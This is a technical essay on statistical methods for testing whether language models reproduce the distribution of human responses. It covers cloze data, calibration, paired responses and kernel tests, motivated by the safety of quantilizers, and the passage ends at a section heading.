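The Provo Corpus (Luke and Christianson, 2018) contains 55 English passages of about 50 words each, taken from news, fiction and science writing. At each of 2,687 points, about 40 people read the passage up to that point and guessed the next word. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used these guesses to test three language models. The models are long out of date, but the method is still useful.

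For each context, they sampled whole words from the model and compared each word's share of the samples with its share of the human guesses. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if none of the sampled words appear among the human guesses.

| Compared with people's guesses | Average distance |
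|---|---|
| Half of the people against the other half | 0.42 |
| BLOOM | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.82 |

Because Ilia and Aziz had limited access to BLOOM, they tested it on a random 669 of the contexts. They tested ChatGPT on a random 500. GPT-2 did well where the text nearly determined the next word, and worst where people's guesses varied most. Training it further on other Provo passages did not help, so unfamiliar material was probably not the problem. They also replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones, and had to replace about 60% before the distances looked like those between two groups of people.

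The distance of 0.42 between the two halves is entirely sampling error, because both halves come from the same group of people, split at random. If 20 words were equally likely, for example, two groups of 20 people would differ by 0.51 on average. With thousands of people in each half, the distance would be close to zero.

This also makes 0.42 a lenient target. An imitator with exactly the right probabilities has no sampling error of its own, and 40 guesses have less sampling error than 20, so the imitator's average distance from the 40 guesses would be between 0.21 and 0.42. A model that scored 0.42 could therefore still have the wrong probabilities. The models in the table all scored well above 0.42, so their probabilities were clearly wrong.

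### Why calibration error missed the mismatch

GPT-2 looked excellent on expected calibration error, a common measure of whether a model's probabilities can be trusted. The measure uses only the model's most probable word in each context. It groups contexts by that word's probability and checks how often the word is the one in the original text. GPT-2's average error was 0.02, better than the 0.14 for people's own guesses.

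GPT-2 could score this well because the measure counts only the top word. Like the calibration tests on chess moves, it also does not detect grouping loss.

Ilia and Aziz then counted the top word as correct when it matched the most common human guess. By this measure, people's own guesses had an error of 0.60, because their most common guess is correct 100% of the time by definition, but on average only about 40% of people gave it. The measure counts that gap as overcaution, so a perfect imitator would fail.

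### Training on several answers

In ordinary training text, most contexts appear with only one continuation. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested whether training on several continuations would help. They trained GPT-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model tuned to follow instructions, on most of the Provo passages and tested them on the rest.

| Additional training | GPT-2 | Mistral |
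|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Original text | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Most common guess in each context | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Half of the people against the other half | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the guesses closed about 85% of the gap between Mistral and the human baseline. But the most common guess alone accounted for four-fifths of that improvement, and in a separate experiment GPT-2 gained almost nothing from more than 16 guesses per context. This is partly because omitting a word that 1% of people would choose adds only about 0.01 to the distance, so the score can level off before a model has learned much about rarely chosen words.

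The training also reduced Mistral's share of correct answers on 55 factual questions from 59.0% to 12.7%. Training on the original text alone reduced it to 22.9%, so most of the loss did not come from seeing varied answers. Groot and colleagues warn that other features of the training may have contributed.

### Results from 2026

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) tested Pythia, a family of models from 2023, on 3,085 sentence beginnings with at least 100 human answers each. Larger versions generally matched people better, but the best model assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people gave.

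Words that 1% of people gave received roughly the right probability on average. This is encouraging but limited evidence about rare actions, because the comparison leaves out words that nobody gave, which are the ones that can make K infinite.

Answers from models tuned to follow instructions tend to vary too little. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) compared 100 people with 100 samples from each of three models on a simpler task, naming the first word that a cue brings to mind. For "beach", people gave 30 different words, and 47% gave "sand". Mistral gave 17 different words and Llama gave four. Qwen, the largest of the three, gave "sand" every time. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people's answers to two sentence-completion tasks were also spread more evenly than those of any model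 tested, including Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4.1.

The widest comparison, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments that cover more than words. Repeated answers from the same model varied so little that the researchers instead asked each model to predict the distribution of people's answers. For the average answers to text questions, the squared correlation was 0.59 between the best model and people, and 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Newer models do better, but models are improving more slowly on these experiments than in mathematics or coding.

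For a quantilizer, a model that always gives the most common answer may be safer than these distances suggest. If Qwen always says "sand", its distance from people on "beach" is 0.53, but K is only 1/0.47, or about 2.1. An imitator that matched people except for giving 1% probability to a word nobody would say would have a distance of only 0.01 but an infinite K. However, a quantilizer using Qwen here would have only one word to choose from.

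### What 40 answers leave out

If people take an action 1% of the time in some context, the chance that none of 40 people takes it is 0.99^40, or 67%. With 100 people it is still 37%. If none of the 40 takes an action, the true rate could be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence. If one of the 40 takes it, the true rate could be as low as 0.13%.

One of the Provo contexts shows how much this leaves out. Groot and colleagues list 35 guesses for what follows "There are now rumblings that". Six people said "are", four said "can", and 11 words appeared only once. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next person gives a new word is the share of answers that appeared only once, which here is 11 out of 35, or about 31%.

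So nearly a third of the human distribution probably lies in words not on the list. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of an accurate imitator's distribution could take all its words from that third. For these words, the 35 answers can't distinguish an imitator with the right probabilities from one that overestimates some of their probabilities a hundredfold.

Nair and Oh (2026) found indirect evidence in *Clozing the Gap* that people's expectations are finer-grained than such small samples can show. In most comparisons, GPT-2's probabilities predicted how long people took to read each word better than human guesses did. GPT-2 lost this advantage when the researchers estimated its probabilities from only as many sampled words as there were human guesses, about 40 to 90 per context. This suggests that the human guesses had done worse partly because there were too few of them.

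Forty answers per context are enough to distinguish the uniform case from the concentrated one, which one answer per context cannot do. In the uniform case, the action would appear in about a third of the Provo contexts, usually from just one person. In the concentrated case, it would appear in about 27 contexts, and everybody would take it there. Even two answers per context would be enough to separate these cases. With forty, the tester would learn that rates differ between contexts and would find the extreme ones, but could not tell a context with a rate of 0.5% from one with a rate of 2%.

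### Whole replies

When people write whole sentences, they rarely write exactly the same one, so *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) measures how different two texts are. It uses the share of words or short phrases that don't match, the same share for parts of speech, and the distance between embeddings, which reflects differences in meaning. The data cover translation, sentence simplification, storytelling and everyday dialogue, with at least five human-written texts for each input.

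For each input, they calculated the distances between pairs of human texts, between pairs of model texts, and between human and model texts. If the model writes as people do, all three sets of distances should be similar. They also compared two groups of people on every task except dialogue, where five replies per dialogue were too few to split.

The models varied too little in translation and simplification. Ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, while all ten model translations used the same wording. In dialogue and storytelling, the models varied too much. When a speaker had to take a business call, people all told them to go ahead, while DialoGPT, a dialogue model based on GPT-2, mostly produced long statements, some of them incoherent.

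More recent models may err in the other direction in dialogue too, by varying too little. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that 50 attempts by a Gemini or GPT model at the same conversational turn shared most of their short word sequences. Part of this similarity may come from the one-line summary of the turn that the models received, and the study had no repeated human replies for comparison.

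Similar distances don't show that the replies themselves are similar. Giulianelli and colleagues found a dialogue containing a marriage proposal in which the model's distances matched people's even though several of its replies made no sense. Rare replies are also harder to detect here than in next-word guessing. If 1% of people would give a certain kind of reply, the chance that at least one of five people gives it is only 4.9%.

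For a particular safety question, a tester can record only the decision in each reply and ignore the wording, which avoids the need to measure distances. For example, replies to an offer to delete a file could be counted as yes, no or something else. Repeats are then common again, and 299 replies to the same offer could test a claimed 1% rate of acceptance.

### A population or one person

Forty people who each answer once are a sample from a population if the tester recruits them from it at random. Ilia and Aziz assume that all the answers in a context come from one distribution, but note that they don't know the participants' backgrounds. If the mixture of backgrounds differs from the target population's, even a perfect imitator of the recruits could fail to match the target population's answers.

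The Provo guesses also come from only 478 people, who each supplied about 225. No one answered twice in the same context, but the same person often answered in different contexts. A tester who averages over contexts should allow for this by resampling people, as Carlson did with chess players.

*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) likens prompting a model many times to asking one person many times. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave the maximum rating every time in one condition, while people's ratings varied. But GPT-2 learned from the writing of many people, and its samples could vary as answers from a population do, though this needs to be measured.

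To learn how one person's choices vary, a tester has to ask that person again. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 US adults. Each participant spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

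The researchers then asked a language model to answer questions as each participant would, without showing it that participant's answers to those questions. In the current version of the study, they used Claude Opus 5.5 and also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers. The table shows how often predictions matched the participants' first answers to the social survey.

| Prediction based on | Match |
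|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with training on other participants | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing more about a person clearly helped on the survey, but not in the economic games. There, simulations based on the interview and survey had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than always predicting the average choice (0.28). People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two rounds. After collecting the data, three of the researchers cofounded a company that sells simulations of human behavior.

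A simulation can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so the ratio of 72.8 to 79.5 doesn't mean that the best prompted simulation was 92% as good as the person. A person who says yes to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A simulation that always says yes will match that person 80% of the time, while one with exactly the right probabilities will match only 68% of the time. Scoring by single-answer matches therefore rewards a simulation for never giving the less common answer, as top-move accuracy does in chess.

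Memory and changes of mind also affect self-agreement. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than if they had chosen afresh. People whose opinions changed look less consistent. Park and colleagues compared their two-week results with earlier surveys that questioned people again after two years. Consistency was higher after two weeks on 108 of the 131 comparable questions. Fewer changes of opinion, better memory, or both could explain the difference.

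*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 people the same 88 questions twice, about two weeks apart, and found an average self-agreement of 81.7%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 79.5% because it gives partial credit for numerical answers that were close. In both studies, each person answered each question only twice, which gives almost no information about how often one person makes a rare choice.

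The same data provide much more information about the population, because over 1,000 people answered each survey question, so an answer that 1% of people choose should appear about ten times. The simulations' answers varied too little. They had 70% of the spread of people's answers when the simulations were given only demographic facts, and 87% when they were given interviews and surveys. A survey question can have this many responses because everyone sees the same words, but if the context includes each person's life, every context is unique again.

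### Guessing and writing

An imitator of writers should match what people write, but the Provo participants were guessing what somebody else had written. Nair and Oh point out that guessing has no time limit, so people can reflect in ways they may not while reading or talking, and suggest timed versions of the task. Even with a time limit, though, guessers would not know where the writer was taking the sentence.

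The calibration results suggest that guessers and writers differ. If they chose words with the same probabilities, the most common guess would appear in the original text about as often as its share of the guesses predicts, but the average discrepancy was 0.14. Random error in those shares is an unlikely explanation, because using fewer guesses would increase that error, yet the discrepancy fell to 0.11 when Ilia and Aziz used only half of them.

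Instructions can also change the answers. The collectors of the dialogue data that Giulianelli and colleagues used had told people to avoid short replies such as "Sure" and to write at least eight to ten words. An imitator that said "Sure" as often as people normally do would look wrong on these data. Each person also wrote up to three replies to the same dialogue and may have tried to make them different.

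For simulated chatbot users, the missing stakes may matter more. Forty people could read the conversation in which the chatbot offers to delete the only copy of a thesis, and then write the next message. None would lose a thesis by agreeing, and none would know whether the real user had a backup. It would help to tell them the user's goal and circumstances, and to pay them according to the outcome, as in the economic games. Neither would fully reproduce the original choice, so even thousands of answers might give a precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

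### Which contexts to ask about

The contexts in these datasets are short. Nearly all the sentence beginnings Jacobs and Grobol used have seven to ten words, and psychologists wrote them to range from predictable to unpredictable. The dialogues have fewer than eight turns. Ilia and Aziz found that context length made no difference to GPT-2's errors, but their passages were only about 50 words long, so this is weak evidence about conversations that run to thousands of words.

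A random sample of real contexts would represent the average context fairly, but it would contain few dangerous ones. If one context in a thousand involves something irreversible, a sample as large as Provo would include about three. The tester could draw those contexts 100 times as often as the others and give each a hundredth of the usual weight when calculating averages. This requires recognizing the dangerous contexts beforehand, which is the same problem as choosing test functions for unknown harms.

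Asking many people the same question lets the tester choose contexts that people rarely reach on their own, including those that a quantilizer creates. The number of answers limits how many contexts the tester can cover. At 299 answers per context, the roughly 107,000 guesses in Provo would cover only about 360 contexts, though measuring an imitator's average error takes just two answers per context.

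## Two responses per context: measuring the error directly

Two answers reveal almost nothing about the human probabilities in a single context, but over many contexts they show how much those probabilities vary. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates this with a large set of coins, each flipped twice. If heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each occur for about a quarter of the coins, nearly all the coins must be close to fair. Half of all flips are heads, so the average probability of heads is one half. If that probability varied much from coin to coin, more than half of the coins would land the same way twice.

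A coin with bias p lands heads on all of k flips with probability p^k, so the share of coins that do this estimates the average of p^k, called the kth moment. With t flips per coin, the tester can estimate the first t moments. Tian and colleagues show that the flips contain no other information about the biases, because the chance of any particular number of heads in t flips is a polynomial in p of degree t, and its average over the coins depends only on those moments. With one flip per coin, the tester can estimate only the average bias, which is the same in the uniform and concentrated cases. A second flip lets the tester also estimate the average of p², and therefore the variance.

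### Two people in each of 100,000 contexts

Suppose the imitator gives an action a 1% probability in each of 100,000 contexts, and two people drawn independently from the population respond to each one. In the uniform case, both people take the action with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or in about 10 contexts. In the concentrated case, the two people always agree, so both take the action in about 1,000 contexts. Even 1,000 contexts would usually be enough to tell the cases apart, since the expected counts would be 0.1 and 10, respectively.

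Milder variation is harder to detect. If people take the action 2% of the time in half of the contexts and never in the rest, both people take it in about 20 of the 100,000 contexts, compared with 10 in the uniform case. A test that rejects the imitator at 16 or more such contexts has a false alarm rate of about 5% and detects this error about 84% of the time. With 10,000 contexts, the expected counts fall to 2 and 1. Keeping the false alarm rate below 5% then requires a threshold of 4, and the test detects the error only 14% of the time.

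If all the probabilities were ten times smaller, the tester would need a hundred times as many contexts, or 10 million, to expect counts of 20 and 10 again. The tester can get higher counts by grouping several actions together. If each context offers 20 different actions with a predicted probability of 1% each, counting agreement on any of them raises the expected counts for 100,000 contexts to 400 and 200, but the result then describes the 20 actions as a group.

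### The average squared error

Most imitators give different probabilities in different contexts, so the tester needs a more general formula. Let A1 be 1 if the first person takes the action and 0 otherwise, and define A2 in the same way for the second person. For each context, the tester calculates

(m − A1)(m − A2) = m² − m(A1 + A2) + A1·A2.

If people take the action with probability p in that context, A1 and A2 each average p. Because the two people respond independently, the product A1·A2 averages p². The whole expression therefore averages

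m² − 2mp + p² = (m − p)².

Its mean over all the contexts is an unbiased estimate of the imitator's average squared error, however p varies from one context to another.

One response is enough to estimate the first two terms, but not p². A1 is always 0 or 1, so its square equals A1 and averages p, not p². With one response, the tester can only calculate (m − A1)², which averages (m − p)² + p(1 − p), the squared error plus the variance in people's choices.

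The table applies the formula to the expected counts for 100,000 contexts, with an imitator that always predicts 1%.

| Human probabilities | Both take the action | One does | Neither does | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% everywhere | 10 | 1,980 | 98,010 | 0 |
| 2% in half, never in the rest | 20 | 1,960 | 98,020 | 0.0001 |
| Always in 1%, never in the rest | 1,000 | 0 | 99,000 | 0.0099 |

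A context contributes 0.9801 when both people take the action, −0.0099 when only one does, and 0.0001 when neither does. The value for a single context therefore means little, and the average over a small sample can be negative.

If the imitator is right everywhere and the observed counts exactly match the expected ones, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the average gap between m and p is at most about 0.8 percentage points. With one response per context, no assumption-free limit for this imitator could go below 1.98 points. The two-response limit also keeps shrinking as the tester adds contexts.

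Pairs also let us separate grouping loss from randomness. Two people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half of the disagreement rate estimates the randomness. In the chess example with the pawn, 18% of pairs would disagree, so randomness would account for 0.09 of the total error of 0.25 and grouping loss for the other 0.16. If people took the pawn half the time in both positions, half of the pairs would disagree, and randomness would account for the full 0.25.

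### Small errors and large ratios

Squared error, like total variation distance, can be small even when K is infinite. Predicting 1% for an action people never take and 51% for an action they take half the time both give a squared error of 0.0001, but K is infinite for the first action and 1.02 for the second.

Dividing each context's value by m² gives a relative measure whose expected value is (1 − p/m)². This equals 1 wherever people never take the action, so its average over contexts can't be less than the share of such contexts. But the division also magnifies the noise. For an imitator that correctly predicts 1% everywhere, the measure's average over 100,000 contexts has a standard deviation of about 0.3. Reducing that to 0.01 would take about 100 million contexts.

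Even unlimited pairs can't always show whether K is finite. Suppose people take the action 0.67% of the time in 90% of contexts and 4% of the time in the other 10%. The average of p is then 1% and the average of p² is 0.0002. Both averages are the same if people instead take the action 2% of the time in half of the contexts and never in the rest. Pairs therefore can't distinguish the two cases, although K is 1.5 in the first and infinite in the second. A third response per context would distinguish them in principle, but the tester would need about five million contexts to do it reliably.

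### Training an imitator on pairs

The squared-error formula gives an average over contexts. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train the imitator to estimate its own error for each context. They collect two independent responses to every training context and train the imitator to predict the first, then the second with the first as an input. They compare seeing the first response to a student looking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material.

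Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of heads. If it has learned that the coin is fair, the first flip provides no new information, and the prediction for the second should stay at 50%. If the 50% instead averages over two equally likely coins, one with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 10% chance, heads on the first flip makes the 90% coin more likely. The prediction for the second flip should then rise to 82%.

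A model is second-order calibrated if it is calibrated and also gives the correct variance of the true probabilities among the contexts it treats alike. Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds for single responses exactly when the model's predictions for pairs of responses are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Training on pairs with standard methods therefore encourages second-order calibration.

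Write m(a|x) for the predicted probability that the first response is a, and m(a|a,x) for the probability that the second is a when the first was a. The variance is

V(a|x) = m(a|x) × [m(a|a,x) − m(a|x)].

Multiplying m(a|x) by m(a|a,x) gives the predicted probability that both people choose a, which for a calibrated model is the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average of p leaves the variance of p. After training, the tester doesn't need a real first response and can give the model a as if someone had already chosen it.

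The same two numbers can be used to test for responses that people never give. Let C = m(a|x)/m(a|a,x). Johnson and colleagues prove that, among contexts that a calibrated model treats alike, the fraction in which people never give response a is at most 1 − C. The table shows the values a calibrated model would output if it treated all contexts alike.

| Human probabilities | m(a\|x) | m(a\|a,x) | Limit on share of "never" contexts (1 − C) | True share |
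|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% everywhere | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% in half, never in the rest | 1% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.67% in 90%, 4% in 10% | 1% | 2% | 50% | 0% |
| Always in 1%, never in the rest | 1% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The limit is exact when the human probability is either zero or a single fixed value. When it varies in other ways, as in the third row, the limit is too pessimistic.

A related inequality in the same paper limits how often the imitator can greatly overestimate a response's probability. If C is 0.95, the response is one that people never give in at most 5% of the contexts, and the imitator overestimates its probability by a factor of two or more in at most 17%.

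A quantilizer could use this test to discard any action for which 1 − C is above, for example, 5%. However, the guarantee covers only methods that choose actions using only the model's outputs, and a utility function may depend on details of the context that the imitator ignores. Suppose the imitator treats 100 contexts alike, and people sometimes delete the file in 95 of them but never in the other five. Deletion can pass the 5% limit. If the utility function ranks deletion first only in those five contexts, then whenever the quantilizer deletes the file because of that ranking, it does something people would never do in that context.

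### Images, digits of π and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues first tested pair training on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, some of them ambiguous. At least 50 people labeled each image as one of ten things, such as a truck or a deer. The models had to predict the share of people who gave each label. The researchers pretrained the models on a larger set, trained them on half of the images, and tested them on the rest. They also made a harder version with extra labels and scrambled pixels. The table compares each method's prediction of its own squared error with the actual squared error, summed over the labels.

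| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks, using their disagreement | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Uncertainty-aware network, single labels | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Same kind of network, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks' errors almost tripled on the harder version, but the disagreement among them stayed the same. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they match people. Pair training gave accurate error estimates without making the predictions worse. The pair-trained network's predicted errors were also the closest to the actual errors within groups of images, with a discrepancy of 0.009, compared with 0.039 for the eight networks.

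The second experiment used written responses. The researchers trained a small language model to answer requests for facts about particular digits of π. Each training response was a randomly chosen true statement about the digit, such as which digit it was, how it was spelled or whether it was even. The model had learned the 236th digit, which is eight, but not the 2,506th.

| Digit | Statement | As first response | As second response, after itself | C |
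|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236th | "That's eight" | 5.7% | 5.5% | 1.05 |
| 2,506th | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 2,506th | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.22% | 2.4% | 0.09 |

These values make sense because about half of all digits are even and a tenth are sevens. Across 120 sampled statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts.

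This worked even for statements with a probability of 0.2%, because the same phrases recur for thousands of digits and the model could learn from all of them. Conversations between people are less regular. Johnson and colleagues point out that in realistic settings the model may also be unsure about style, which lowers C even for responses that people would give. C should never exceed 1, but it reached around 10,000 on some malformed statements, so the researchers recommend discarding responses with a C far from 1 in either direction. This precaution matters for a quantilizer because an agent searching for high-utility actions could well find such responses.

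In the third experiment, a model imitated experts crossing a grid that contained a frozen lake. One patch of the lake was unsafe, and its location changed between episodes. The experts always knew where it was, but the model could see it only half the time. Both experts in a training pair faced the same unsafe patch. When the patch was visible, the model's routes resembled the experts', including shortcuts across the lake. When it was hidden, discarding routes whose C differed from 1 by more than 0.05 left only those that went around the lake. The paper presents this as a proof of concept and shows sample routes, but doesn't report a rate of unsafe crossings.

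This works only if the two experts share hidden facts. If each had faced a different unsafe patch, crossing at any given place would have looked like ordinary variation between experts. A tester can thus include a fact in the context by making sure that both people know it, even if the imitator never sees it. In the thesis example, both people would need to know whether the user had a backup.

### Intervals without assuming calibration

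The guarantees for V and C assume that the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated. For yes-or-no actions, Johnson and colleagues also show how to avoid this assumption by using a separate set of pairs. For each context in that set, they divide (m − A1)(m − A2) by the model's variance estimate, replacing very small estimates with a fixed minimum. If the average result is 3, the model's variances are about three times too small. Multiplying the variances by an upper confidence limit on this average gives intervals that contain p in a chosen share of contexts, whatever the human distribution is. Barber's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because every context occurs twice.

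For rare actions, the intervals are still wide. One of the paper's examples uses a million pairs and a minimum variance of 0.0004. Even if no scaling is needed, a 95% interval extends about 9 percentage points on either side of the prediction. For an action with a predicted probability of 1%, the interval includes zero, so it puts no limit on K.

### More than two responses

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method to k responses per context. Their model predicts how often each answer will appear among the k responses. For yes-or-no actions, they prove that these predictions, when calibrated, give the first k moments of the human probabilities within each group of contexts. As k grows, the predictions approach the full distribution of those probabilities, with an error that shrinks as 1/√k.

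Two responses per context are enough to estimate the average of p(1 − p), the randomness in squared-error terms. Estimating the best possible log score takes more responses per context, and the required number grows with the desired accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, using more than two labels per image substantially improved estimates of this logarithmic measure of randomness.

More responses per context also mean many more possible combinations of actions. With yes-or-no actions and two responses per context, the formula in Ahdritz and colleagues' guarantee requires about 100,000 contexts in each group to reach an error of 0.01 on their measure at 95% confidence. With ten possible actions and five responses per context, it requires about 28 million. These are worst-case figures, so smaller samples may be enough in practice.

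When a model's predictions can take any value, two contexts may never receive the same prediction, which makes it hard to group contexts by prediction. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, solve this by adding a little random noise to the predictions, which blends contexts with similar predictions. The tester can then estimate the second-order calibration error from n pairs, and the error of that estimate shrinks at about 1/√n. No method can do much better for these noisy predictions. In a simulation, correcting a poorly trained model with 20,000 pairs reduced its second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

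They also tried the method on 300 tasks, each with 20 votes from crowd workers, to find tasks on which two new workers would disagree. The method found 46.4 disagreements per 100 tasks checked, compared with 30.9 for a correction that used only average probabilities and 49.8 for perfect knowledge. The votes were real, but the researchers had constructed the model's scores so that averages would be of little use. The result is therefore better read as a demonstration of what pairs can add than as an estimate of their usual benefit.

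### Splitting a fixed budget

A tester who can collect 200,000 responses could get two in each of 100,000 contexts or 100 in each of 2,000. A context with k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so collecting more responses in fewer contexts increases the total number of pairs. The squared-error formula still works if the tester averages over all the pairs within each context.

The fourth column of the table shows how clearly the tester would detect the error if the imitator predicts 1% in every context, but people take the action 2% of the time in half of the contexts and never in the rest. Each value is the squared error divided by the standard deviation the estimate would have if the imitator were right. The last column shows how many times, on average, the sample would include a kind of context that makes up one in 10,000.

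| Responses per context | Contexts | Pairs | Error in standard deviations | Rare contexts in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1.9 million | 13.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 9.9 million | 31.8 | 0.2 |

Collecting more responses per context is therefore better for measuring errors on rare actions, while sampling more contexts is better for measuring errors in rare contexts. Both kinds of error matter for a quantilizer. If the tester can recognize dangerous contexts beforehand, it makes sense to collect many responses in those and only two in most others.

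Adding contexts can't make up for having few responses in each when the goal is to estimate the full distribution of human probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with t flips of each coin, and measures error by how far, on average, the estimated biases would have to move to match the true ones. When t is small compared with the logarithm of the number of coins, the best achievable worst-case error is proportional to 1/t, however many coins the tester adds. For two flips, Tian and colleagues prove that this error is more than 12.5 percentage points.

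Studies of human ratings also find that the best split between more items and more ratings per item depends on the goal. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), measures that compare whole distributions of ratings could detect a difference on two datasets with 1,000 total ratings, but they needed 40 to 100 ratings per item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, for some yes-or-no comparisons with large budgets, labeling more items is better than relabeling the same ones.

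A tester who only wants to know which of two imitators has the smaller squared error doesn't need second responses, because the randomness in human choices adds the same amount to both measured errors. The same applies to comparing traffic simulators with proper scores.

### Dependent responses

All of these methods require the two responses to be independent given the context. Even slight dependence can ruin the estimate for a rare action. If each person takes the action with probability p and the two responses have correlation r, both people take it with probability p² + r·p(1 − p). With p = 1% and r = 0.01, this probability is about 0.0002, twice its value for independent responses. A perfect imitator would then appear to have the same error as in the case where the probability is 2% in half of the contexts.

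Such a correlation could arise if the second person sometimes saw the first one's answer, or if the tester recruited both members of each pair from the same place and habits differed between places. Assigning people to contexts at random and keeping their answers private avoids both problems.

Asking the same person twice causes a much larger error when the imitator is supposed to match a population. Suppose 1% of people always take the action and the others never do. The population's probability is then 1% in every context, so the imitator is right. But a person who takes the action once will take it again, so the tester would count about 1,000 contexts with two occurrences, as in the concentrated case, instead of 10.

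### Contexts that cannot be recreated

Some contexts can't be presented to a second person. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen only once per patient. A tester can show recruits a chat log, but the recruits may choose differently because they don't have the original user's stakes.

Pairing the original user's response, A1, with one recruit's response, A2, is a partial remedy. If real users take the action with probability p and recruits with probability q, the product (m − A1)(m − A2) averages (m − p)(m − q). This is zero whenever the imitator matches real users (m = p), however the recruits behave, so an average clearly different from zero is evidence against the imitator. But an average near zero doesn't show that the imitator is right, because the expected product is also zero where the imitator matches the recruits (m = q), and positive and negative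 values can cancel across contexts.

For a driver in traffic, it may be impossible to get a second response to the same situation, even from a recruited person. The closest substitute is another driver's response in a similar situation x′. On average, the product then equals [m(a|x) − p(a|x)] × [m(a|x′) − p(a|x′)]. This is close to the squared error if the imitator makes nearly the same mistake in both situations. If it overestimates the action's probability in one and underestimates it in the other, this value is negative and can cancel out errors elsewhere.

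## Conditional two-sample tests: letting similar contexts stand in for repeats

Statisticians have developed several tests that use responses from similar contexts in place of repeats. These conditional two-sample tests check whether two sources of responses, here people and the imitator, have the same distribution given the context. Jin and colleagues designed theirs for contexts described by hundreds or thousands of numbers, such as photographs.

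### Measuring the difference with a kernel

A kernel k(a,b) measures how similar two responses a and b are. The simplest kernel is 1 if the responses are the same and 0 if they differ. For responses that are numbers or embeddings, a common choice is exp(−distance/γ), which is 1 for identical responses and falls toward 0 as they get further apart. The constant γ, called the bandwidth, sets how quickly it falls. Every kernel corresponds to a way of turning each response into a possibly infinite list of numbers, so that multiplying the lists for a and b entry by entry and adding up the products gives k(a,b).

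The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in a given context is the distance between the average of these lists over people's responses and their average over the imitator's responses. It also equals the largest difference between people and the imitator in the average value of any test function in a class determined by the kernel. With many standard kernels, the MMD is zero only if the two response distributions are identical.

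The expected conditional maximum mean discrepancy (ECMMD) combines the contexts by averaging the squared MMD over them. To write it as a formula, draw a context at random, two human responses A1 and A2 to it, and two imitator responses B1 and B2, all independent given the context. Then

ECMMD² = average of [k(A1,A2) + k(B1,B2) − k(A1,B2) − k(A2,B1)].

If the imitator matches people, all four terms have the same average and cancel. Suppose instead that people say yes 90% of the time in every context and the imitator says yes 50% of the time. With the same-or-different kernel, two human responses match with probability 0.82, two imitator responses match with probability 0.5, and a human and an imitator response match with probability 0.5, so ECMMD² is 0.82 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.32.

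Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024) prove in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* that with a suitable kernel, ECMMD is zero only if the two sources agree in all contexts except a set with probability zero. The term k(A1,A2) is difficult to estimate because it needs two human responses to the same context, but each context is seen only once. The other terms need at most one human response, and the imitator can supply the rest.

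### Why an ordinary test on pairs fails

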